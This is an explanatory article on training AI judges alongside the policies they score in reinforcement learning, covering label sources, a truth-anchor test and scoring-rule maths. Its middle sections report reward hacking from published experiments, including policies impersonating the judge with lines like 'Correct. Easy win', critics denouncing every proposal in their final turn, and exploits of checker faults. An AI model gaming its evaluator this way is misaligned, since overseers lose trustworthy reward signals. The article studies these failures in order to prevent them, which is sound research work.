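# What to train an AI judge on when it learns alongside the models it judges: ground truth, fresh human labels or game outcomes

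## How a judge is trained alongside the models it judges

Developers train large language models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes an answer, something scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. In mathematics and coding, a program can often do the scoring by comparing the final answer with a known one or by running tests. Most work can't be scored this way. For example, no program can check whether a summary of a long document is faithful or a research plan is sound. For these tasks, developers use a judge, a person or model whose verdict on an answer becomes the training reward. The model trained on these verdicts is called the policy.

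The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare outputs, a reward model learns to imitate their comparisons, and the policy trains on the reward model's scores. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) describe these steps in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* and note that developers usually repeat them. A later variant, reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), prompts a language model to judge the outputs instead. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a Google DeepMind blog post, Brown-Cohen and Kenton give the practical reason that people cannot judge long tasks fast enough, since a single attempt can run to millions of tokens (word fragments). They add that even coding is only partly checkable, since code can pass its tests and still be hard to maintain.

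A co-trained judge changes during the same run as the policy, while a frozen judge stays the same. To improve, the co-trained judge needs a label source, meaning a checker, person, model or event that supplies the verdict it should have given.

### Single answers, critiques and debates

In the simplest set-up, the judge reads a question and one answer, but not the private reasoning that preceded the answer, and decides whether the answer is correct. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) had their judge vote eight times on each answer. The reward was the share of favourable votes, so six favourable votes gave 0.75.

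In a critique game, one policy, the generator, writes an answer, and an opposing policy, the critic, reads it and writes an objection. The judge reads both and then votes. If the generator's reward is r, the critic's is 1 − r, so one can gain only at the other's expense. In some versions, the generator also writes a rebuttal. Kenton and colleagues trained one model on both roles at once, using a different prompt for each.

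Critique games are a form of debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018 as a way to train AI systems. In other forms of debate, each side brings its own answer, or the experimenter assigns the sides. In every form, the hope is that a judge who could not find an error alone may recognise it once a capable opponent has pointed it out. The transcript is everything the judge sees before the verdict, from the question to the last rebuttal.

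The debate usually serves only to produce a training signal. Brown-Cohen and Kenton keep only the generator's first answer for deployment, so they tolerate a critic that lies as long as the first answers are correct.

### One round of co-training

A round of co-training has five steps.

1. The policy takes a question and writes several answers, o₁ to o_G. In a debate, each answer grows into a full transcript.
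2. The judge reads each transcript and gives it a score rᵢ between 0 and 1.
3. The training algorithm updates the policy on those scores. A common method, GRPO, first computes how far each score stands above or below the others for the same question, Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation, and then makes answers with positive Aᵢ more likely and the rest less so.
4. A label yᵢ arrives from the label source: 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one. It may cover only a few of the transcripts, and it may come much later than the verdict.
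5. The training algorithm updates the judge so that its scores move toward the labels, for instance by reducing the cross-entropy loss −[yᵢ log rᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − rᵢ)].

With a frozen judge, the round ends after step 3. Whether or not the judge is frozen, the policy learns from the verdict and never directly from the label. A developer can therefore buy a small number of labels, train the judge on them, and use the judge to score everything else.

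In *Cooper*, Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025) trained a judge alongside a policy on mathematics questions. The policy wrote 16 answers to each question. The judge, a 1.5-billion-parameter classifier, scored them with access to a reference answer, and the policy trained on the scores with GRPO. To update the judge, they used a rule-based program, Math-Verify, to pick one answer that matched the reference. A helper model rewrote that answer to end in a wrong result, and Math-Verify checked that the result was wrong. The judge then trained on the pair with the loss −log σ(R(correct) − R(wrong)), where R is its raw score and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the correct answer's score rises relative to the wrong answer's.

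The steps need not alternate this tightly. Developers who train on human feedback tend to run them one after another and collect new labels after a certain number of policy updates. Casper and colleagues write that collecting too often wastes information in the labels already collected, while collecting too rarely lets the policy drift into regions where the reward model is unreliable. In *VeriCUA* (2026), a system for agents that operate a computer through its screen, the judge itself is trained by reinforcement learning. Its reward depends on whether its verdict was correct, and its verdicts set the agent's reward.

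### False positives and false negatives

A judge that accepts or rejects answers can make two kinds of error. A false positive is a wrong answer that it accepts, and a false negative is a correct answer that it rejects. The false-positive rate is the share of all wrong answers that the judge accepts.

A label source's false-positive and false-negative rates can differ widely. In a test by Hong and colleagues on 549 correct and 549 wrong answers to mathematics problems, the small language model Qwen3-4B accepted 58 of the wrong answers (a false-positive rate of about 11%) and rejected 6 of the correct ones (a false-negative rate of about 1%). Math-Verify accepted only 15 wrong answers (3%) but rejected 204 correct ones (37%), mostly because it could not extract a result from an unfamiliar format. A judge that trains on labels from such sources can inherit their errors.

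When the judge accepts a wrong answer during training (a false positive), the update makes similar answers more common, so the judge grades more of them in the next round. A false-positive rate of 11% on ordinary answers therefore does not predict the rate after a thousand updates. A false negative withholds reward from a correct answer, which slows learning and can push the policy away from a sound method.

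Kenton and colleagues track both errors at once with the Matthews correlation coefficient. With TP and TN for correct acceptances and rejections, and FP and FN for the two errors, it is

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)].

A perfect judge has an MCC of 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness has an MCC of 0. They measure reward hacking by the fall in MCC during training. Reward hacking occurs when a policy raises the score the judge gives it without raising the quality that the score should measure.

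### What training does to a fixed judge

The case for updating a judge is based on what happens when judges stay fixed. Kenton and colleagues trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class policy on competition mathematics, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a frozen judge. They used the correct answers only to measure progress, not to train the judge or the policy. On held-out questions, the policy began slightly below the judge's accuracy of about 67% and soon passed it, so a weaker model was supervising a stronger one, as the researchers intended.

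With a single answer and no critic, the judge's reward kept rising, but true accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. The policy had learned to tailor its answers to the judge by declaring problems flawed, using authoritative language and inserting comments in the voice of the judge or of an imaginary critic who could find no fault. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its answers contained such impersonation. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

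In one transcript, a boss adds letters 1 to 9 to a pile in order, and a secretary always types the top one. Letter 8 is done by lunch, and the task is to count the typing orders still possible for the afternoon. The policy assumed that letter 9 always comes next, so it counted only the subsets of the first seven letters that might be left and answered 2⁷ = 128. But letter 9 may already be done, or may arrive at any point during the afternoon. If k of the first seven letters are left, there are k + 2 possible orders, and summing over all the subsets gives 704. The policy's answer included lines such as "Correct. Easy win", and the judge produced a false positive by repeating the argument step by step and accepting it.

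In a further run on a fifth of the data, the gap between training and fresh questions was much smaller for the judge's reward than for true accuracy. Kenton and colleagues infer that such tricks for fooling a judge generalise more easily than mathematical skill, perhaps because the judge has the same weakness on every question.

Adding a critic raised peak accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%. Accuracy then stayed near that peak, and the judge's MCC held up for much longer. Training directly on the true answers reached 77.3%, so debate recovered about 45% of the gap between 72.6% and 77.3%. The gain in peak accuracy is small, and the 77.3% figure comes from a single run. Avoiding a decline in accuracy matters more in practice, because a developer without true answers cannot tell when accuracy peaks and stop training then.

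This training required a limit on how much the critic could show the judge. In early runs without one, the critic's objections grew long, their length alone swayed the judge, and the critic won on almost every question. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that accuracy then collapsed. Limits of 50, 100 or 150 words prevented the collapse but cut short any objection that needed more words. Even under the limit, the critic stopped following its instruction to confirm correct solutions, because it was rewarded only when the generator lost.

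A second 2026 experiment, which Kenton and colleagues discuss as concurrent work, shows the critic's part in the problem more fully. In its protocol, Propose-Critique-Decide, a proposer answers a question, a critic responds, and the judge accepts or rejects the proposal. A longer version adds a rebuttal and a final statement by the critic. Both debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B, the judge was the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B, and the questions came from the harder levels of a standard mathematics set. In the longer version, the judge's agreement with the truth dropped sharply after about 50 training steps, mainly because it rejected a growing number of correct proposals. The critic had learned to condemn every proposal in harsh, emotive terms. Often it first agreed with the proposal and then denounced it in the last turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. When the stronger Qwen3-30B was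 the judge, the same trend appeared more slowly.

Proposal accuracy still rose, and with the weak judge it ended higher than for a proposer trained without a critic. This may be because each update compares a proposal with others for the same question, so one that the judge rejects slightly less often is reinforced even if the judge rejects nearly all of them. The evidence is thin, since the published curves come from one random seed. Kenton and colleagues also point out that the debaters could already solve most of the questions, and think this is why the experimenters capped the debaters' reasoning at 768 tokens.

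In the two experiments, a generator without an opponent led one judge to make false positives, and an unrestrained critic with the last word led the other to make false negatives. Neither judge had a way to correct itself. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reviews this line of work and still lists preventing judge exploitation as an open challenge.

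*Cooper* compares a frozen judge with an updated one, which neither debate study does. Hong and colleagues started from a policy that averaged 54.9% accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks. After training against the frozen judge, its accuracy fell to 38.9%, while the judge's rewards climbed to nearly 1.0. With the updated judge, rewards stayed around 0.5 and accuracy rose to 58.0%. The frozen judge failed even though it could see the reference answer, an advantage most judges will not have. A policy trained on the Math-Verify checker alone reached 57.5%, so where a checker can score every answer, the co-trained judge added half a point. Its larger benefit was avoiding the collapse seen with the frozen judge. Both policies in the study were small, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters.

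A fixed judge becomes less reliable even without deliberate deception, because any improvement in the policy changes what the judge has to read, a problem known as distribution shift. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robots, notes that a verifier's original accuracy figures stop holding once a policy trains against it. *J-Zero* (2026) describes a system that updates its judge to suit the latest policy. A strong policy rarely writes an obviously bad answer, so the judge has to separate good answers from slightly better ones. The judge's accuracy on a standard test rose from 92.6% to 94.0% over the run. Debate judges face the same shift in the arguments they read. *Beyond Risk Cues* (2026), on detecting scam videos, trains its judge partly on debates by the trained debater, because arguments written by a teacher model may differ from those the judge will read in use.

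### The case for leaving the judge alone

A fixed judge gives the policy a stable target. A score of 0.8 means the same at the end of training as at the start, and a developer can study the judge's weaknesses once. Stranges and Yang (2026) argue in *What Is Missing* that a judge that changes with the policy also changes the feedback, which may make training unstable. They tested the idea on an 8-billion-parameter model that criticised its own answers. The trained model won 52.0% of comparisons with the original when the frozen starting version wrote the critiques and 51.3% when the version in training wrote them, a difference that was not statistically significant. Their changing judge received no labels and changed only because it was the policy, so the result has little bearing on a judge that learns from outside corrections.

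*Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026), in which a judge and a generator trained against each other, provides better evidence of instability. On a task involving research grants, the rate at which the generator fooled the judge swung up and down, though it repeatedly recovered. Some tasks also needed a judge substantially larger than the generator, which made training more expensive. Labelling only what the policy currently writes carries a subtler risk. Casper and colleagues explain that features the judge overrates become common in the data, while features it underrates disappear. New labels then can't correct the underrating, because the policy no longer produces answers with those features.

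A developer can also change the game without changing the judge. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), which involved no training, adding a critic improved a weak judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five test pairings and gave no benefit in the other two. Kenton and colleagues think debate is more likely than continual reward model updates to work on more capable systems, because the opponent gets stronger as the policy does. This is a conjecture, since they did not test the two approaches against each other.

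Another option is to choose a better fixed judge. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), policies trained against judges that gave verdicts without reasoning first showed severe reward hacking, while policies trained against reasoning judges kept improving, as scored by a larger model. The larger model may have blind spots too, so part of the improvement may reflect errors it shares with the reasoning judges. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suspect that strong optimisation will find flaws in any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, unless something in the training counteracts this.

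Debate is compatible with updating the judge, and the word limits in the DeepMind runs leave room for a judge that learns to discount length and bluster. The same study gives slight support for training the judge. Kenton and colleagues found that the critic's model learned to classify solutions reasonably well when they trained it on true answers to act as a judge. It progressed slowly when they instead rewarded it for convincing the frozen judge of the truth, perhaps because that judge was too noisy or too hard to persuade.

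### Where the labels can come from

Step 4 of the loop requires labels for updating the judge. A ground-truth label comes from a known answer, a passed test or a checked proof. A planted error, like those in the rewritten solutions in *Cooper*, also provides a label because the flaw is deliberate. Fresh human labels are judgements on the current policy's outputs. They are hard to keep fresh because, as *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* notes, collecting them offline delays training while the policy changes. The judge's own verdicts, and the debate wins they decide, take almost no effort to produce but add no outside information about the truth. Later verdicts by a judge with more time or evidence fall between these and the labels from outside sources. A delayed outcome is an event that settles the question, such as a forecast coming true or failing.

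| Label source | What it costs | How soon it arrives | Who or what decides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable answer | Little per label, once someone has written the questions and answers or tests | Within the training step | A program that compares, runs or proves |
| Planted error | A rewrite of a good answer and a check that the flaw is real | Within the training step | Whoever inserted the flaw |
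| Fresh human label | Paid time, which grows with the length and difficulty of the output | After a round of labelling, when the policy may have changed | A person reading the transcript |
| The judge's own verdict | Almost nothing | At once | The judge |
| Debate win | The computation for the debate | At the end of the debate | The judge, through the rules of the game |
| Later, better-informed verdict | More debate, evidence or computation per question | After the longer examination | The same judge or another one, with more to go on |
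| Real-world outcome | Record-keeping and the wait; a simulation costs computation | Anywhere from minutes to years | The event itself |

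## What makes a training signal informative about the truth

A label can correct a judge only if it carries information that the judge's own verdict lacks. This is hard to check during training, because a judge gets steadily better at matching whatever labels it receives, including useless ones. A developer can check it beforehand with a simple test and elementary probability.

### The truth-anchor test

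Suppose a judge gives similar scores to a correct answer and a wrong one. A label source can teach the judge to tell such answers apart if it would usually give the correct one a higher label. Such a source is a truth anchor for answers of that kind. A source that would treat both answers alike can't teach the judge the difference, however many labels it provides.

The test also has a numerical form. Among the answers to which the judge gives the score p, compare the share of correct answers that the source labels 1 with the share of wrong answers that it labels 1:

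J(p) = P(L = 1 | correct, p) − P(L = 1 | wrong, p),

where L is the label. Statisticians call this difference Youden's index. It is 1 for a perfect source, 0 for a source whose labels have nothing to do with correctness, and negative for a source that favours wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of automatic checkers, use the index over all answers at once. Holding the judge's score fixed makes the test stricter. Suppose a judge is right on 80% of correct answers and 80% of wrong ones. A source that merely copied its verdicts would have an overall index of 0.6, but among answers with the same score its index would be 0.

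To run the test, a developer needs some answers of known correctness, such as good answers with planted errors. These answers should resemble what the policy writes to get accepted, since a source can pass the test on some answers and fail it on others. Casper and colleagues describe a robot hand that was trained to grasp an object using human ratings of flat images. It learned to move into the raters' line of sight to the object instead of reaching for it, because the raters could not see the difference. Gupta and Joshi report a similar gap in a program, a mathematics checker that accepts answers off by one whenever the reference answer is 10,000 or more.

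### What a judge learns from its labels

A scoring rule sets a penalty for a stated probability once the outcome is known. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) traces the idea to the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who in 1950 looked for a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not "play". A rule is proper if forecasters minimize their average penalty by stating the probability they believe, and strictly proper if every other statement gives them a higher average penalty. Brier's penalty is (q − L)², where q is the stated probability and L is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The logarithmic penalty is −log q if the event happens and −log(1 − q) if it doesn't, which is the cross-entropy loss from step 5 of the training round. Both are strictly proper.

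When a judge trains on labels, the "event" is that the source labels the answer 1. Suppose this happens for a fraction π of the transcripts of a certain kind. If the judge gives them all the score q, its average cross-entropy loss is

−π log q − (1 − π) log(1 − q).

The slope of this expression in q is (q − π) / [q(1 − q)], which is negative below π and positive above it, so the loss is lowest at q = π. The average Brier penalty is also lowest there, since it equals (q − π)² + π(1 − π). Waghmare and Ziegel prove more generally that only the probability of the outcome given the available information minimises a strictly proper rule. The judge therefore converges to P(L = 1 | transcript).

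Correctness appears nowhere in that expression. It enters only through the behaviour of the label source. Let T be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the source accepts wrong answers at the rate ρ⁺ and rejects correct ones at the rate ρ⁻ on transcripts of a given kind, then

P(L = 1 | transcript) = ρ⁺ + (1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻) × P(T = 1 | transcript).

The factor in brackets is Youden's index again. When it is 1, the judge learns the probability that the answer is correct, but when it is 0, the judge learns only how often the source accepts answers of that kind.

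The result applies to a judge with unlimited data and enough flexibility to fit it, and only to transcripts that occur in the labelled data. If the policy produces a new style of argument, the judge's score for it depends on how the judge happens to generalise.

Some developers reward the judge only for reaching the right verdict, as in the computer-use system VeriCUA. This is equivalent to a penalty of 1 for a wrong verdict and 0 for a right one. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) classes this rule as proper but not strictly proper, because it depends only on whether the probability is above or below one half. A judge trained on it learns which label is more likely, but not by how much. It learns to accept an answer that the source would accept 55% of the time just as it learns to accept one that the source would accept 95% of the time.

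### An example with 1,000 answers

Suppose a policy has written 1,000 answers, 500 true and 500 false. A persuasive feature, such as an invented account of double-checking the result, appears in 200 of the false answers and none of the true ones. Human labellers accept 90% of those 200 answers and judge the other 800 correctly.

| Answers | Number | Accepted under true labels | Accepted under human labels |
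|---|---|---|---|
| True | 500 | 500 (100%) | 500 (100%) |
| False, with the persuasive feature | 200 | 0 (0%) | 180 (90%) |
| False, without it | 300 | 0 (0%) | 0 (0%) |

For answers with the feature, a judge trained on the true labels converges to a score of 0, while a judge trained on the human labels converges to 0.9. The second judge's training worked correctly, since 0.9 is the probability that a labeller accepts such an answer.

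The damage is greatest when the judge cannot work out the answers itself and has only the feature to go by. Both sets of labels accept 500 of the 800 answers without the feature, so the judge learns to score those answers at 62.5%. If it trains on true labels, it learns to score answers with the feature at 0, treating the feature as a warning. Training on human labels instead teaches it to score them at 90% and treat the feature as evidence of truth, even though those labels are right on 820 of the 1,000 answers and have a respectable overall Youden's index of 1 − 180/500 = 0.64.

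The policy then makes the error more common. Even if the judge matches the human labels on every other answer, the average reward at the start is (500 + 180) / 1,000 = 0.68. By adding the feature to all its false answers, the policy can raise the average to (500 + 450) / 1,000 = 0.95 without answering any more questions correctly. The labellers would be right on only 55% of these new answers, although they judge the same way as before. Mixing some true labels into the human ones would lower the 0.9 average reward for false answers with the feature in proportion to the share of true labels.

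The assumption that people are right about everything else is too optimistic. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment in which evaluators missed more than half of the critical errors in summaries, even though they had unlimited time.

### Random noise and systematic error

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, distinguish two kinds of checker error. Random noise depends only on whether the answer is correct. Systematic error depends on features of the question or the answer, such as whether the answer contains a certain word.

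The labellers in the example make 180 mistakes, all on persuasive answers. If they instead made mistakes at random, with an 18% chance on every answer, the judge would converge to 0.82 on true answers and 0.18 on false ones, with or without the persuasive feature. The scores would be less extreme than they should be, but true answers would still score higher than false ones, and a threshold of one half would give correct verdicts.

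More labels help in the random case. An acceptance rate estimated from 200 labels is typically off by about 3 percentage points, and one estimated from 20,000 by about 0.3. In the systematic case, 20,000 labels only give a more precise estimate of the misleading 90% figure.

A majority vote among several labellers makes random errors rarer, but it makes errors that most labellers share more common. If five independent labellers each err at random 18% of the time, the majority is wrong about 4% of the time. If they each accept a persuasive false answer 90% of the time, the majority accepts it 99% of the time.

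*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) makes a related argument about raters who work under prolonged stress. If stress shifts each rater's preferences in a different direction, the effects tend to cancel when labels are averaged, but a lasting shift in one direction remains, even if the raters never influence one another. The paper proposes an audit for such shifts and does not claim to have measured one. Using AI models as labellers does not remove the problem, since models make many of the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading models, used as judges, were worth about two independent votes.

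Experiments support the view that random noise has a mild effect on a judge. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) describes a reward model trained with increasing shares of random labels. The model scored 0.804 on a standard test when a quarter of the labels were random and 0.757 when half were. Its score fell to 0.532, close to the chance level of 0.5, only when all of them were.

Policies that train directly on noisy rewards are sometimes less tolerant of noise. Lv and colleagues, whose work Gupta and Joshi review, reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on a mathematics test, against 75.9% with clean rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed 30%, even though the overall index was still 0.4, which in theory should only have slowed learning.

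Egashira and colleagues tested systematic errors by adding faults to a perfect checker of long sums. When the checker accepted any answer containing "Certainly", the policy put the word at the start of mostly correct working, and its accuracy levelled off below what clean training achieved. When the word was "python", the policy wrote imitation computer code with an arbitrary number as its output, and its accuracy fell almost to zero. The harm depended on how easily the policy could find the fault and on what else changed when the policy used it. The checker's initial false-positive rate did not predict the outcome. The checker in these experiments was fixed, but a judge that has learned a systematic error from its labels exposes its policy to the same danger.

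### When the judge supplies its own labels

A self-referential signal takes its target from the judge's own verdicts. Let z be the judge's raw output and p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) its score. For a target t, the derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to z is p − t, so training moves the score towards the target. The table applies this to three targets that a judge can produce on its own, and to a reward for agreeing with itself.

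| Training signal | Slope of the loss in z | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| The judge's own probability, t = p | p − p = 0 | None |
| A verdict sampled with probability p | p − 1 or p, averaging 0 | Random drift |
| The thresholded verdict: t = 1 if p > ½, otherwise 0 | p − 1 above ½; p below ½ | Moves towards 1 or 0 |
| A reward for self-agreement, p² + (1 − p)² | −2(2p − 1)p(1 − p) | Moves towards 1 or 0 |

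A judge trained with its own probability as the target learns nothing, because its output already matches the target. This assumes that the training code holds the target fixed during the update, as it usually does. If the target changes with the judge's score, the loss measures the judge's uncertainty, and training makes the judge more certain whether or not its verdict is right.

A sampled verdict is 1 with probability p and 0 with probability 1 − p, so the average slope is p(p − 1) + (1 − p)p = 0. Each update still moves the score a little, but in a random direction unrelated to the truth.

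Thresholding turns a slight leaning into a target of 0 or 1. After three updates with a step size of 1 in z, a judge that starts at 0.60 has moved through 0.69 and 0.75 to 0.80, and one that starts at 0.40 has moved through 0.31 and 0.25 to 0.20. These updates are the same whether the answer is true or false.

Two independent votes by the same judge agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². This is lowest at p = ½ and highest at 0 and 1, so rewarding agreement also pushes the judge towards whichever verdict it already favours. In the 1,000-answer example, if a judge has learned to score persuasive false answers at 0.9, either of these last two signals would move that score towards 1.

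All four signals fail the truth-anchor test, because correct and wrong answers with the same score receive the same labels on average. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) prove a related result for a policy rewarded for matching its own majority answer. With a penalty of strength β for departing from the current policy, the ideal update multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β), whether or not that answer is right. If the majority answer stays the same and each update makes it more likely, the policy ends up giving that answer every time.

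These calculations treat each transcript separately. But a judge uses the same parameters for every transcript, so becoming more certain about one can change its verdict on another. That change may be an improvement, but nothing in the signal makes improvement more likely.

### Swapping true and false

Reversing every verdict changes p to 1 − p throughout. The self-agreement reward stays the same because its two terms swap. The loss on thresholded verdicts also stays the same, because it is −log of the larger of p and 1 − p.

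A judge that gives 0.99 to every true answer and 0.01 to every false one has an average loss of about 0.01 against its own thresholded verdicts. A judge with those scores swapped has the same loss, although it is wrong about every answer. Against true labels, the first judge's loss would still be 0.01, while the second's would be 4.6.

A judge that starts out fairly accurate is unlikely to reverse all its verdicts, but a partial reversal also leaves the loss unchanged. Because the loss is a sum over transcripts, the judge could reverse only its verdicts on the 200 persuasive answers without changing the total. Partial reversal is the realistic danger because training rewards the policy for finding a group of false answers that the judge accepts.

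Economists and computer scientists have studied the same problem in paying people for reports that nobody can verify. If everyone agrees to report "yes" for "no" and "no" for "yes", a payment rule based only on the reports cannot detect the swap. *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (2016) shows that guarding against this requires some knowledge of what the participants believed beforehand. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (2023) proves that such a swap can be an equilibrium, but describes people as exceedingly unlikely to coordinate on it. That reassurance concerns a complete swap among separate people, and it applies less well to a judge with a weakness that training can make worse.

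Adding logical constraints narrows the possibilities but does not single out truth. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) proposed finding what a model knows by using the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. The method trains a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. If p⁺ is the probe's score for a question answered "yes" and p⁻ its score for the same question answered "no", the loss is

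[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is zero when the two scores add up to 1, and the second discourages the probe from scoring both one half. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that any yes-or-no property of the question can bring this loss to zero. The probe can do this by giving scores of 1 and 0 when the property is present, and 0 and 1 when it is absent. In one experiment, they added the opinion of a fictional expert called Alice to film reviews. Probes that should have detected whether a review was positive learned to predict Alice's opinion instead.

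The original Contrast-Consistent Search method uses labels at the end to decide which side of the probe means "true". *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* (2023) notes that statements joined by "and" can settle this without labels. "A and B" is true only if both parts are. If the probe had true and false completely swapped, it would treat "A and B" like "A or B", which would reveal the swap. But a person with consistent false beliefs also obeys the rules for "and", so this check cannot distinguish the truth from such a person's opinions.

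### Who decides a game

A "game outcome" can mean a checkmate or a win in a debate, and these are very different labels. Before using a game outcome as a label, a developer has to establish who or what decides the winner.

The rules of chess determine the result, whatever either player thinks of the position, so a program can learn from games against itself. A proof checker or a compiler is similarly independent of the model that wrote the proof or the code. He et al. point out that a compiler does not become a weaker checker as the model improves. In other games, the environment determines the result, as when a simulated robot either reaches its target or falls over.

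Such labels are reliable about the question they settle, which may be narrower than the one the developer wants answered. Winning a chess game does not show that the winner's commentary was right. Gupta and Joshi note that the proof checker Lean verifies the proof of a formal statement, but not that the statement expresses the intended problem.

When a person picks the winner of a game, the outcome is a human label, with the strengths and blind spots of that person's judgement. If another model picks instead, the label carries that model's errors, which the judge may share. Zhou (2026) found in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* that when a model learns to produce wrong answers that it accepts as correct itself, those answers often deceive models from other families too.

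In the debates and critique games described earlier, the judge picks the winner. If it then trains to predict who won, its label is its own thresholded verdict, so the calculation above also applies here. Even if the debate improved the verdict, recording it as a "win" adds no further information.

Statisticians also sometimes describe scoring rules as a game. In *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules* (2014), a forecaster states a probability, and Nature then reveals what happened. The score rewards honesty because the forecaster has no say in the outcome. A judge scored on debates that it decides does have a say, so its score may not reward honesty.

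### What a pretrained judge already knows

One objection to this is that a language model has already read an enormous amount of text, much of it accurate, so a judge can often recognise a correct answer without further labels. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) make this case in detail in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*. They point out that several methods without outside labels have matched training on true labels, and argue that the supervision comes from what the model learned in pretraining. These methods look for a coherent set of answers, meaning that each is easy to predict from the rest.

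Choosing answers that fit together can overturn a judgement made on one question alone. In an example by Qiu and colleagues, mayonnaise is not the most likely sauce for burgers or for chips when each is considered separately. But people who choose it for one usually choose it for the other, so "mayonnaise for both" is the most likely pair of answers. In the same way, a judge might drop a mistaken verdict because the verdict conflicts with many of the judge's other answers.

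Their guarantee depends on how closely the pretrained model approximates the source of the correct answers. If the texts it learned from repeat a persuasive falsehood, that falsehood may be consistent with everything else it learned. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) tested a case where the model lacked the relevant knowledge. The experimenters defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, and did not tell the model. Their label-free method did no better than guessing. A few labelled pairs would have contained the missing information, which the model's own judgments of poetry could not supply.

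A judge may also have knowledge that its verdicts don't reflect. In Zhou's experiments, a judge told to recompute each answer still accepted 72% of the wrong ones, but it accepted only about 1% when it had to write down its own answer first. Labels from such independent solutions can pass the truth-anchor test because they draw on knowledge that ordinary verdicts don't use. They are still limited by the judge's ability to solve the problem.

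Training a judge on its own judgments can preserve what it has learned or make it more decisive, but cannot correct an error it makes consistently. It can also make a well-calibrated judge worse. Suppose a judge gives a score of 0.6 to each answer in a group, and 60% of the answers are correct. Its average cross-entropy loss against the truth is 0.67. If training on its own thresholded verdicts moves the score to 0.99, the judge accepts the same answers as before and is right just as often, but the loss rises to 1.85.

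## Training the judge on answers that can be checked

When a program can check answers, a developer can label all of the policy's output within seconds. These labels pass the truth-anchor test wherever the checker is accurate, because a persuasive style does not affect whether an answer matches the key or code passes its tests.

A developer with such a checker could use it to reward the policy directly, without a judge. But a judge can assess every step of a solution, while an answer key covers only the final answer. A judge trained on checkable questions might also be able to grade questions without checkable answers, although that needs a separate test.

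### One round, from questions to audit

A round of training on verified labels has six steps.

1. The developer collects questions with known answers and divides them into three sets: one to train the policy, one to train the judge and one for audits.
2. The current policy answers the judge's questions.
3. A checker labels each answer right or wrong.
4. The developer balances the right and wrong answers, by selecting or reweighting them.
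5. The training algorithm updates the judge on the labelled answers.
6. The policy trains on the new judge's scores. The developer then compares the judge's verdicts with the true labels on the audit questions, which neither model has trained on.

The right checker depends on the task. An exact match is enough for a multiple-choice letter. In mathematics, a symbolic algebra program can verify that 1/2 and 0.5 are equal. For code, the checker runs tests. For an agent that operates a computer, a script can inspect the machine afterwards, for example to check that the right file exists. A proof checker verifies every step of a formal proof, so its label covers the reasoning as well as the result.

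In step 2, it helps to include some answers from earlier versions of the policy so that the judge keeps training on old tricks. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues did this in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024). For step 5, they found that comparing pairs of answers and scoring each answer separately gave similar results.

*RL Tango* (2025) describes a judge that, without step 4, quickly collapsed to calling every answer wrong. The policy got most questions wrong at first, so most of the judge's labels were "wrong". To prevent this, the researchers weighted each answer by the inverse square root of the number of answers in its group, right or wrong. If 10 of 100 answers are right, each right answer gets three times the weight of a wrong one, and the wrong answers together outweigh the right ones by 3 to 1 instead of 9 to 1.

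Balancing also changes what the judge's scores mean. Suppose the policy is right 90% of the time, but the judge trains on equal numbers of right and wrong answers. The judge will learn to give 0.5 to an answer that offers no evidence either way, although such an answer is right nine times out of ten. This would mislead anyone who reads the score as a probability, but it does little harm when the policy learns by comparing answers to the same question, because their order stays the same.

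### Planted errors

As the policy improves, it makes fewer mistakes for the judge to learn from. A developer can create more by adding errors to correct answers, as Hong and colleagues do with a helper model in *Cooper*.

Their correct examples come from Math-Verify. When it accepts an answer, it is right 96% of the time (its precision), so its acceptances are safe to use as labels. Its rejections are not safe to use, because it accepts only 63% of correct answers (its recall).

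Hong and colleagues still rely on a rejection to confirm that each planted error is real. This is safer than it looks, because each rewrite starts from an answer that Math-Verify could read, and the helper model is told to change the result. The judge skips any question that yields no valid pair.

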